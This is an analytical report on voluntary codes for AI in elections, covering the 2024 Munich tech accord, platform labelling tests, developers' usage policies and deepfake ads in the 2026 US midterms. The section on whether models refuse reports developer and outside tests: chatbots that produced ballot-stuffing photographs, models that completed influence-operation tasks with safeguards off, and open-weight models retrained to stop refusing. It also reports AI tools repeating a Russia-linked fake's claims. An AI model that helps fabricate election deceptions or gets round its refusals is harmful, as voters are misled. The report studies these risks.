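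Full Fact used its own AI tools to monitor claims that more than a thousand candidates made on social media. Its *Glasgow candidate’s ‘illustrative’ AI campaign videos don’t show real events* describes two videos by Arzoo Waqqar Abdullah, an independent standing for the Scottish parliament. They showed him meeting voters, speaking at rallies and visiting a school and a hospital, none of which had happened. Each caption ended with a note calling the video an "illustrative AI scene", which many people would have had to click "see more" to read. After Full Fact contacted him, Abdullah took the posts down and uploaded the videos again with the note at the top.

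Abdullah did so without a pledge or a penalty, and a German party that noticed a rival's buried label could have privately asked for much the same. Full Fact had the advantage that it looked at candidates from every party and could publish what it found. Abdullah was also an easy case, because he had already admitted to using AI and had more to lose from looking dishonest than from moving a sentence. A fact-checker's email is unlikely to embarrass a party that deliberately posts unlabelled AI images of migrants.

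The Electoral Commission had a pilot system to detect deepfakes that falsely depict candidates or mislead voters about the election process. It told Full Fact that the Glasgow videos fell outside the pilot because they carried a label, even though many viewers could have missed it. This suggests that a badly placed label was enough to keep material out of the regulator's system. There is no published count of how many British candidates labelled their AI material. Full Fact does not think an expectation to label is enough and wants Parliament to make labels compulsory in the Representation of the People Bill.

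## The Munich accord of technology companies, 2024

Twenty technology companies announced a joint promise about AI and elections on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Technology companies can restrict parties that have not signed an election code. Germany's fairness agreement could not bind the AfD, which never signed it, but the AfD publishes on Facebook, Instagram and X, and those platforms can label or remove a post whatever its author has promised. A company that runs an image generator can also refuse a request from any party.

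O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, reported that Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok presented the accord and that 12 others signed it. X's signature was a surprise because Elon Musk had sharply cut its content-moderation teams. Six more companies had joined by May, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). The final list, the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, has 27 names. Two of them, LinkedIn and GitHub, belong to Microsoft, which signed separately. Others, such as the chip designer Arm and the data-storage company NetApp, have little to do with making or publishing campaign videos. Midjourney, a popular image generator, did not sign.

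### What the companies promised

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines "Deceptive AI Election Content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that either deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders", or give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. A fake recording of a candidate conceding defeat would qualify. The AI posters of migrants that Identity and Democracy published in France probably would not, because they showed no candidate or official and gave no information about voting. The definition also excludes written text and edits made without AI, though the signatories acknowledged that older methods can also mislead people.

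The accord covers large public platforms and open models. It excludes research demonstrations and services intended mainly for businesses, so an enterprise tool that a party's advertising agency rents could fall outside it.

The signatories made eight commitments. They promised to support technology for identifying AI content, assess their own models for election risks, and try to detect deceptive content on their platforms and "appropriately address" it. They also promised to share good practice with each other, tell the public what they were doing, keep consulting outside experts, and support public education.

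Most of the accord's commitments are promises to try. One goal is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions", and the "and/or" means a company could pursue it through research alone. Another is "swift and proportionate responses", but the accord sets no deadline. Under the commitment on addressing deceptive content, a response "may include" publishing a policy or adding context to a post. The companies did not promise to remove anything. The Indian platforms' 2019 code was weak, but it did set a three-hour deadline for silence-period orders.

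The companies that signed the accord accepted no reporting schedule, auditor or penalty. A signatory could meet the transparency commitment by publishing its policies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the accord was not meant to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped to win over such varied companies, and X might well have refused a stricter text. The companies had a respectable reason not to promise to remove deceptive AI content, since they had also committed to protecting satire and political expression.

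The accord mentions "responsible campaign practices" as something elections need, but it contains no requests of parties. Some signatories restricted parties through their own rules for customers. According to the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), OpenAI banned the use of its tools for political campaigning, and ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, banned political advertising and the impersonation of candidates. Meta had required political advertisers to disclose some uses of AI since January 2024, a month before the accord.

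The commitments ran only "through 2024". Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) argued that companies should replace them with something permanent, because protections tied to an election season miss what happens outside it. In June 2026, Verified Voting's coalition letter, *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026), still asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections, although several had by then published their own election rules.

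### How the Brennan Center rated the answers

In May 2024 Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, told reporters it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", and he wrote to the signatories for details. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, used three sources for its assessment, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025): Warner's letter, the updates that signatories posted on the accord's website in September 2024, and their replies to its email of 18 December, which asked what specific actions they had taken.

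According to the Brennan Center, 85 per cent of the companies answered Warner. Fourteen posted an update on the website, and 12 replied to the Brennan Center. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok did all three. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

The researchers rated every answer on every commitment. The methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that a company "met" a commitment if it described specific actions that covered most of the accord's own examples. The researchers rated general statements "partially met" and silence "not met", and marked a commitment not applicable if it did not suit a company's products. They kept each company's best rating from the three rounds. The table counts those best ratings from the Brennan Center (2025) spreadsheet,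 which rates each company separately.

| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met or no information | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to identify AI content | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assess models for election risks | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Detect deceptive content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Address deceptive content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Share practices across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
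| Be transparent to the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Engage with outside experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Educate the public | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

Companies received a rating of "met" in 75 of the 196 applicable cases, or 38 per cent. Google and OpenAI met all eight commitments, while NetApp and Zefr, an advertising-technology company, met none.

The ratings measure what companies reported, which may differ a lot from what they did. The Brennan Center assumed good faith and did not check claims against outside evidence. It blamed the accord for this, because the signatories had agreed on no common measures and had given independent groups no way to audit them. Across the three rounds, about two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report. Microsoft, for example, was rated "not met" for assessing its models because it did not describe such tests, though it may still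 have run them.

Relying on companies' own accounts could also inflate their ratings. Amazon (2025) told the Brennan Center that it tested its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, but did not mention elections. The researchers still rated it as having met the commitment to assess models for election risks. Inflection, a chatbot developer, got the same rating for a reply organised around the separate AI commitments that companies had made to the White House. So at least two of the six companies with the top rating on that commitment received it without showing that they had looked at elections.

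A better scoring method would not have fixed this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric to score companies on those earlier promises. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. But these scores also relied on company disclosures, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to score higher than an equally careful one that publishes less.

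### What the companies say they blocked

Two signatories published counts of the image requests they had refused. OpenAI estimated in its reply to the Brennan Center that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before the US election. Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024) reported that the company's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for images of the same five people that month.

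Those are large numbers, and some of the refused images would probably have caused trouble. But many people ask for a picture of a president for harmless reasons, and one persistent user can account for dozens of refusals. Neither company reported how many requests for such images got through. AlgorithmWatch found that some did, at least in Europe, when it tested tools from OpenAI and other companies in 2024. The companies have since replaced those models, but the test dates from the year the accord covered.

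Other figures have even less to do with the accord. TikTok told the Brennan Center that in the third quarter of 2024 it had removed more than 97 per cent of videos that broke its integrity and authenticity rules before anyone reported them. The figure includes videos made without AI and omits violations that TikTok never found. GitHub reported acting against software projects designed to produce abusive synthetic media but gave no number. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had trained more than 4,700 people at over 150 sessions for political groups. In January 2025 it reported hundreds of sessions on deepfakes for more than 3,000 people. The two reports may cover different kinds of training, but outsiders cannot tell without an agreed measure.

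### Do platforms show the labels?

Researchers can test one part of the companies' promises without the companies' cooperation by making images and videos with well-known AI tools, uploading them, and checking whether a label appears. Because the researchers know that every item is AI-made, they avoid the arguments over detection that arose in the German studies.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, did this with 516 posts in October 2025 and repeated the test in March 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded the output of ten generators in September 2026. They also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand for what EU guidelines call deepfakes, a category that includes realistic scenes with invented people. They found 43 among posts that had turned up in searches for subjects such as war, floods and Trump.

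| Test | Material | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |
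| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 realistic fakes found in searches on risky subjects | 14 (33%) |

All of these platforms except Pinterest belong to companies that signed the accord. In the 2025 test, Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that labeling had improved by March 2026 on every platform except Instagram.

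The low rates have a technical cause that the accord did little to address. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identified nine platforms that look for provenance data attached when a file is made. This works only if the generator writes a record that the platform reads. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to output from its AI site, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind that standard. IPTC, the body behind a rival metadata format that Meta does use, reported in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) that Instagram recognised some Meta images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. The accord's signatories had promised to explore ways of sharing technical signals, and they could have settled on one format.

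When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had also lost most of the original provenance data, although watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read generally survived. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded file. If someone saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may have no provenance data to read, even if the first labelled the video correctly. The signatories promised to work towards attaching such data when their models made content, but they did not promise to preserve it when their platforms processed an upload.

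Labels can also be hard to see. Instagram displayed only 60 per cent of its AI labels directly on the post, and YouTube displayed 82 per cent. Viewers had to open the description to find the rest.

Platforms labelled 61 per cent of the untampered files that researchers uploaded in September, but 33 per cent of the realistic fakes that searches found already circulating on risky subjects. This gap probably matters most for elections. The makers of the circulating fakes could have removed or avoided provenance data. The 33 per cent figure is less certain because it rests on only 43 posts and on human judgement. The coders required clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

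These tests all came after the accord had lapsed, so they cannot settle whether it worked. The closest thing to a check from 2024 is the count of French parties' AI images, none of which had a label. That count began on 1 May, and Meta started labelling images from other companies' generators the same month, so it may have begun before the labelling system was working properly.

The later improvement does not count in the accord's favour either. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a UK parliamentary briefing from January 2026, which reported that X, a signatory, had no specific AI-labelling measures apart from Community Notes, the comments that users attach to posts. By August 2026 X had automatic labels. The EU's AI Act began to require provenance data from generators that same month, though existing systems had four more months to comply, and EU guidance already expected large platforms to label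 realistic fakes. Those rules are a likelier reason for X's change than the accord, which had expired 20 months earlier. They may also explain part of Instagram's rise from 14 per cent in March to 82 per cent in September, although the two tests used different generators and the later one involved only 17 uploads.

### Why a quieter 2024 is weak evidence

In May 2024 Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told CyberScoop that "the proof is in the pudding", meaning people could judge the companies after the elections. Many observers agreed afterwards that AI had done less damage than feared. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections. The Brennan Center, which wanted stronger rules, accepted that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed a major result.

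Just Security still listed deepfakes of politicians endorsing their opponents, hundreds of unreliable AI-generated news sites, and disputes over whether recordings of politicians were authentic. US intelligence agencies identified Russian and Iranian uses of generative AI. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over evidence of Russian interference and, according to Just Security, cited extensive use of AI. Meta's percentage does not rule out such cases, because it covers only content that fact-checkers reviewed, not the fakes they missed, and does not measure how much harm a single well-timed recording did.

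Even if AI did matter little in 2024, the accord cannot be the whole reason, because Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia had voted before the companies signed it. Elsewhere there were other reasons. Experts had told O'Brien and Swenson that cheaper and simpler forms of misinformation remained a major threat, and a campaign that can mislead people with a clipped quotation may have little use for a deepfake. Independently of the accord, the US communications regulator had also confirmed that AI voices in automated phone calls were illegal, after calls using a clone of Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

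Tracing the fakes that circulated could help separate these explanations by showing whether fewer came from signatories' tools than from Midjourney or from open-weight models running on private computers. The companies' refusal counts cannot settle this, since they do not show whether people gave up after a refusal or opened a different program. Stability AI, for example, told the Brennan Center that it screened requests made through its online service, but the Brennan Center noted that this account did not cover models people download.

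The strongest point in the companies' favor is that two signatories, OpenAI and Google, kept their most persuasive tools away from most campaigns in 2024. By May both had demonstrated realistic video generators, Sora and Veo, but had not released them widely, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not expect Sora to come out before an election that year. The accord did not require the companies to hold these tools back, and they may have had commercial or technical reasons for doing so. People have since used Sora to make fakes such as the 2025 clip of Spanish lawmakers under arrest, so the quiet of 2024 is a poor guide to later elections, whatever caused it.

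## Model developers' rules and the 2026 US midterms

The Munich accord's promises expired at the end of 2024, and America's two main parties had made no pledge to each other about AI. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the main voluntary limits on campaigns' use of AI were the rules AI companies wrote for their own products.

### Where a developer can intervene

Suppose a campaign worker asks a chatbot for a photograph of a rival candidate taking a bribe. The developer's usage policy, its rules for what customers may do with its models, will usually forbid this, and the worker agreed to the policy by opening an account. A policy alone doesn't stop the request, so developers also train their models to refuse and add filters that check requests and outputs. If the model refuses, the photograph is never made and nobody has to label, remove or argue about it during the campaign,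 whereas neither India's Election Commission nor a rival party in Germany can act that early.

If the model complies, the developer can still attach provenance data so that a platform can label the photograph or a journalist can trace it to the tool. The developer can also warn the customer or close the account, and it can publish what it learned, as OpenAI has done in regular reports on misuse since February 2024. Such reports alert other companies and may embarrass whoever was responsible.

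Enforcement depends on what the developer can see. A model can identify a request to fabricate a bribe from its wording alone, but a request for one friendly fundraising email looks the same whether ten people or ten million will receive it. A developer that wants to prevent mass messaging therefore has to monitor each account's activity over time.

### What four developers allow

| Developer | Campaign work | Main bans | Change since 2024 |
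|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal work, and drafts that a person will deliver | Mass messaging, chatbots for voters, choosing who gets which message | Now defines banned "campaigning" as mass messaging |
| Anthropic | Campaign content | Deceptive campaigns, faked statements, misleading voting information | Dropped its ban on campaigning |
| Google | No general limit | Deceptive impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes | Gemini now answers election questions |
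| xAI | No general limit | Deceptive impersonation, defamatory or "false light" depictions | Unclear |

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) forbids anyone to use the company's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or draft a speech, but not to produce campaign emails, posts or automated calls in bulk, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. Messages tailored to different groups break the rule even if a staff member checks each one. Because the rule applies to every user, it covers proxy accounts, unlike India's labelling instruction. But OpenAI does not say how many messages count as "scaled", so a volunteer who wants five posts about a candidate has to guess whether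 the rule allows them.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) barred customers from using its model, Claude, to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or donations. By April 2026, *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) listed campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should help with. Anthropic still banned deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics, and misleading information about voting. Its *Usage Policy* now gives these bans in more detail, but according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, this version took effect on 12 November, nine days after the vote. The policy prohibits automated messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin. A campaign could apparently still send honest messages at scale if they disclosed the use of Claude. Claude does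 not produce images, audio or video, so Anthropic's rules matter more for emails and chatbots than for deepfakes.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause against campaigning. Its relevant bans apply only when the user intends to deceive, and Google allows exceptions for artistic or educational work. In March 2024 its chatbot, Gemini, was declining election questions, including ones about Biden and Trump, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Gemini was answering them by June 2026. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, by Google vice-president Richardson (September 2026), promises extra protections against misleading election images but does not describe them.

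xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which has no election clause. Bernard cites a newspaper report that its chatbot, Grok, would happily endorse candidates. Yet the policy forbids portraying a person "in a false light", with no requirement that the user meant to deceive anyone. Read literally, that covers many attack advertisements that Google's wording would miss. xAI is not known to have enforced it against a campaign.

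The relaxation of the rules since 2024 has some merit, because a blanket ban also stops a small campaign from using AI to translate a leaflet, while a rich campaign can hire a translator. But Anthropic and Google now rely mostly on bans on deception, which require somebody to judge what the user intended and what viewers would believe. OpenAI's rule depends more on volume, which OpenAI can measure from account activity. Outsiders cannot measure it, so they cannot check whether OpenAI applies the rule to both parties.

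### Warner's letters

On 16 March 2026, Mark Warner, by then the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the companies again. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* lists 17 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. The list also includes Midjourney, which had not signed the Munich accord.

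Warner (2026) asked companies that make AI models and editing software to attach provenance data and "prominent visible watermarks" to everything their products create, and to require the same, through licences, of companies that resell those tools. He also asked developers to help news organisations authenticate suspicious media quickly, give victims of impersonation a way to report it, and look for impersonation themselves. He asked platforms to screen uploads for provenance data and keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. He did not ask developers to refuse campaign work. His letters set no deadline, and he could only ask for a public commitment.

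Bernard recorded that by 10 June OpenAI and Anthropic had published election plans and Google had updated its elections page. Meta had a statement on labelling and election interference that didn't mention safeguards in its own models. Microsoft appeared not to have updated its 2024 commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy. The plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention Warner's letters, so the companies may have intended to publish the plans anyway. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* noted that part of OpenAI's plan repeated earlier announcements.

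OpenAI's plan came closest to what Warner wanted on provenance. The company added Google's SynthID watermark to its images, kept C2PA metadata, and previewed a public tool that checks an image for both. But Warner had asked for marks that people could see, and these signals only help viewers who suspect an image and run it through the checker.

In June, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), from a civil society coalition, asked every developer and platform to report, before and after the vote, how many election-related problems it had found and what it had done about them. Such reports would have made the rules easier to judge. The 2026 statements from OpenAI and Google contain no such counts, though for 2024 OpenAI had estimated how many images of candidates it refused to make.

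### Three campaigns and their fakes

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, posted a video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. In it, an AI-generated Schumer grins and repeats "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words in an interview about the shutdown, but the committee fabricated the footage. A small mark disclosed the use of AI. X left the video up, although its rules barred deceptive synthetic media likely to cause harm, and the committee faced no known penalty. In March 2026, it posted a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.

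Talarico's opponent, the state attorney general Ken Paxton, used the same method in the autumn. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes a Paxton advertisement in which Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is "nonbinary". The advertisement uses Talarico's real remarks but ends with him drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. An AI notice appears at the bottom of the screen after 20 seconds, so anyone who scrolled past before then saw no label. India's labelling instruction would not have allowed this. No platform is known to have removed the advertisement, and Paxton is not known to have faced a penalty. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Axios, for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on the quotes alone.

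Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in Oregon in May 2026, came closer to a penalty. He had posted many AI-generated videos on social media. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported in July that the Secretary of State's office was investigating whether he had broken a state law that requires campaigns to disclose AI in political advertisements. The law was two years old, and Lockwood's was the test case. Any fine would come after the voters he was trying to reach had already voted.

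None of these campaigns is known to have named the tool it used, which makes the developers' rules very hard to judge. If Paxton's team made the fake Talarico with OpenAI's products, OpenAI's rules failed. If OpenAI's model blocked the request and the team then used another tool, the rules worked but made no difference to what Texans saw. Anyone could run a partial test by uploading the advertisements to Gemini, which can check images, video and audio for the SynthID watermark, and counting how many carry it. A negative result would prove little, because many tools never add the watermark.

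Disclosure became less common as AI advertisements multiplied during the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 33 AI advertisements in May, of which 48 per cent had a notice about AI (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By 4 September it had counted 164, of which 31 per cent had a notice (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The true share of labelled advertisements is probably lower, because the group finds some advertisements by searching for these notices. By mid-October the count had passed 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

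Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 per cent of the advertisements on the September list, and pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11 per cent. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) cited a similar split from the New York Times. An American version of Germany's fairness agreement would have faced the same problem that the AfD posed there.

### What state laws add

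Congress has not regulated AI in political advertising, so most legal duties come from the states. More than 30 had passed some relevant law by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein. The most common kind requires a clear notice on political deepfakes. Colorado and Washington also require a record in the file's metadata. Texas and Maryland prohibit realistic impersonations intended to deceive voters. Montana and Virginia let a candidate sue over an unauthorised imitation of their face or voice.

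Enforcement varies as much as the rules do. In most states the person shown can sue whoever paid for the advertisement, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

Courts ruled against the California and Hawaii laws, finding that neither made enough allowance for parody of politicians, which the First Amendment protects. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, brought the California challenge. Most of the surviving laws exempt satire, which protects comedians but also gives campaigns a defence. Strategists already describe campaign deepfakes as political satire, The Express Tribune reported. A video of a candidate drawing in crayon on a Bible would be difficult to prosecute as an attempt to deceive. More outlandish deepfakes are legally safer, even if some viewers believe them or, as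 the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios, still feel their emotional effect after recognising them as synthetic.

These laws mostly regulate the people who pay for or publish an advertisement. The federal Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which OpenAI supports, would take the same approach by prohibiting people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI media of federal candidates. Bernard pointed out that neither of the two bills OpenAI endorsed seems to place any burden on the companies whose models generate the media.

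### Do the models refuse?

Anthropic published the most detailed figures before the vote. It wrote 600 election prompts, half harmful (such as requests for misinformation) and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step methods of influence operations, Opus 4.7 scored 94 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 per cent.

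The lower scores are probably the better guide to a determined user, who will keep trying after a refusal and can start a new conversation each time. Anthropic wrote, ran and marked the tests itself. It also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but with safeguards off, Opus 4.7 and a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half. The models could therefore give considerable help to anyone who got past the refusals.

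Outside tests found weaker defences, particularly for images. The Brennan Center, which had rated companies' compliance with the Munich accord, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the chatbots consistently pushed back on conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Further tests in October also found significant flaws. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an account in The Atlantic of researchers prompting several chatbots to produce realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Anthropic's near-perfect scores don't contradict this, because its models cannot make photographs.

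On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI announced that its model would now draw a cartoon when someone asks for an image of election interference, or one that might discourage voting. This is a good idea, because the company no longer has to work out whether the person is a teacher, a satirist or a fraudster. A teacher can still use a cartoon of ballot-stuffing, but nobody will mistake it for evidence. However, the change came after early voting had begun in Texas, and it applies to scenes of interference, which campaign fakes such as Paxton's of Talarico did not show.

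Chatbots can also spread false claims from fakes they did not make. On 20 October, a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. Both companies had signed the Munich accord. Rules about what customers may create do little to prevent this, because a voter who asks a chatbot whether the story is true breaks no rule.

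### After the vote

Javaid (2026) concluded for NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the ads had not worked. Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his seat. Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses.

The results do rule out the worst fear, that a party could win simply by flooding the airwaves with fakes. They are weaker evidence that the advertisements had no effect, because a party can lose for many other reasons and might have lost by more without the advertisements. By early October, spending on AI advertisements was just over $100 million, compared with an estimated $10 billion or more for all campaign advertising, so any effect would be hard to find. New York University and Georgetown brought researchers together just before the vote. Bode and Groome (2026) summarised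 the discussions in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* and wrote that basic questions about the technology's effectiveness and appropriate uses were still open.

These assessments look at whether AI influenced voters. Nobody is known to have measured whether developers' rules changed what campaigns made. That question may matter more in the next election, since Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns are still learning how to use AI. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) adds that data AI companies gathered this year will help future advertisements reach very narrow audiences. OpenAI's ban on tailored campaign messages directly covers that use, but Google's and xAI's general policies have no equivalent.

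### Resellers and open-weight models

Many campaigns never deal with a model developer. A consulting firm might build a tool for writing messages to voters on a large developer's model, then sell it to campaigns. The developer would see many requests from one business customer and might not know which campaigns were behind them. The firm would know its clients but would earn nothing by looking for breaches of the developer's policy. Two days after the vote, Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign does not endorse. OpenAI prohibits such chatbots, but the campaigns may have used other companies' models, or OpenAI's through an intermediary. Voters would have no way to tell which model they were talking to.

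Developers have tried to extend their rules down this chain. Anthropic's policy applies to people who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers. In 2024 Anthropic reported working with Amazon and Google, which both sell access to Claude, to detect election misuse, but this detection works only as well as the cloud company's monitoring. Warner's proposed licence terms addressed the same gap, though only for watermarks and similar signals.

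When a campaign runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no record of its requests and no account to close. The campaign can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Meta's policy for Llama, its family of downloadable models, forbids the "creation or promotion of disinformation", as Bernard noted, but Meta cannot see breaches on a private computer.

Defenders of the rules reply that imperfect barriers still make misuse harder and more expensive, and leave traces. The added expense would hardly deter the campaigns that ran the most prominent fakes. The 164 advertisements on Wesleyan's September list cost nearly $80 million to show, or about half a million dollars each, while setting up an open-weight model would add only a few thousand. The barriers matter more to someone working alone who wants a fake ballot photograph within five minutes, gets a cartoon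 instead, and doesn't know how to install another tool.

The point about traces is stronger. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI revealed in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked for help editing status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI took this as a sign of a large and sustained effort. In October it reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fake news stories for small and medium-sized outlets. Legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories, but editors elsewhere now know what to look for.

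Watermarks and user records are most useful when the author is hiding. Paxton's campaign distributed the Genesis video itself, so a watermark would have shown voters only which software the campaign used. The video accusing Talarico of misconduct came from people who did not want to be found. If they had used a tool that adds a watermark or keeps records of its users, investigators would have had a lead.

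## What the codes have in common and where they differ

Tracing a fake helps only if somebody can act on the discovery before people vote. The table compares the codes on this and on the other points that determine whether a campaign's promise has any effect. It includes one pact unrelated to AI, the People's Pledge, which Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren signed in 2012 as candidates for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts. No public body enforced it.

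| Code | Who agreed | Who judges | How fast | Penalty | Who is outside | Can outsiders see and trace a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Code | India's recognised parties, in stages | The Commission | 1 to 34 days for disputed speeches in 2019 and 2024 | Censure, short bans; loss of symbol in theory | Anyone campaigning before the announcement | Yes, the minister or speaker is known |
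| Commission's AI instructions | Nobody; the Commission issued them | The Commission | Three hours to remove misleading posts | None known | Proxy accounts | Labels yes, authors often not |
| Indian platforms, 2019 | Platforms, through their industry body | The companies, in practice | Three hours to acknowledge or process silence-period orders | None | Private messages, in practice | Posts yes, refusals no |
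| Switzerland, 2023 | Five parties | Nobody | No deadline | None | SVP, FDP, local sections | Only if someone detects the AI |
| European Parliament, 2024 | Ten Europe-wide and seven national parties | Nobody | "Promptly" | None | Most national parties | Partly, on official accounts |
| Germany, 2025 | Six parties | Their managements, in private | No deadline | None | AfD, BSW | Missing labels yes, complaints no |
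| Munich accord, 2024 | 27 technology companies and subsidiaries | Nobody | No deadline | None | Midjourney, private users of open-weight models | Mostly what companies report |
| Developers' usage policies, 2026 | Customers, by opening an account | The developer | At once, if the model refuses | A closed account | Users of other tools | Rarely |
| People's Pledge, 2012 | Two candidates | The candidates, with the press watching | Three days to pay | Half the advertisement's cost, to charity | Groups using post or phone calls | Yes, the advertisements are public |

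Those most likely to break a code's rules often have not signed it. International IDEA noticed this before the European code existed. Its *Codes of Conduct on the Rise* (2024) reports that organisers struggled to win over parties on the political fringes, although those parties often spend heavily online. It adds that a code still draws attention to whoever refuses to sign. That attention may worry a party that wants to look respectable, but the AfD was already posting its AI images openly and seems unlikely to mind.

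The table has exceptions in both directions to the idea that codes need a public enforcer. The Commission has more power than any other judge in the table, but it is not known to have penalised anyone for a missing AI label. Brown and Warren had no enforcer, and Brown still paid the penalty twice. The Glasgow candidate moved his AI notice after an email from Full Fact, although he had not signed a code.

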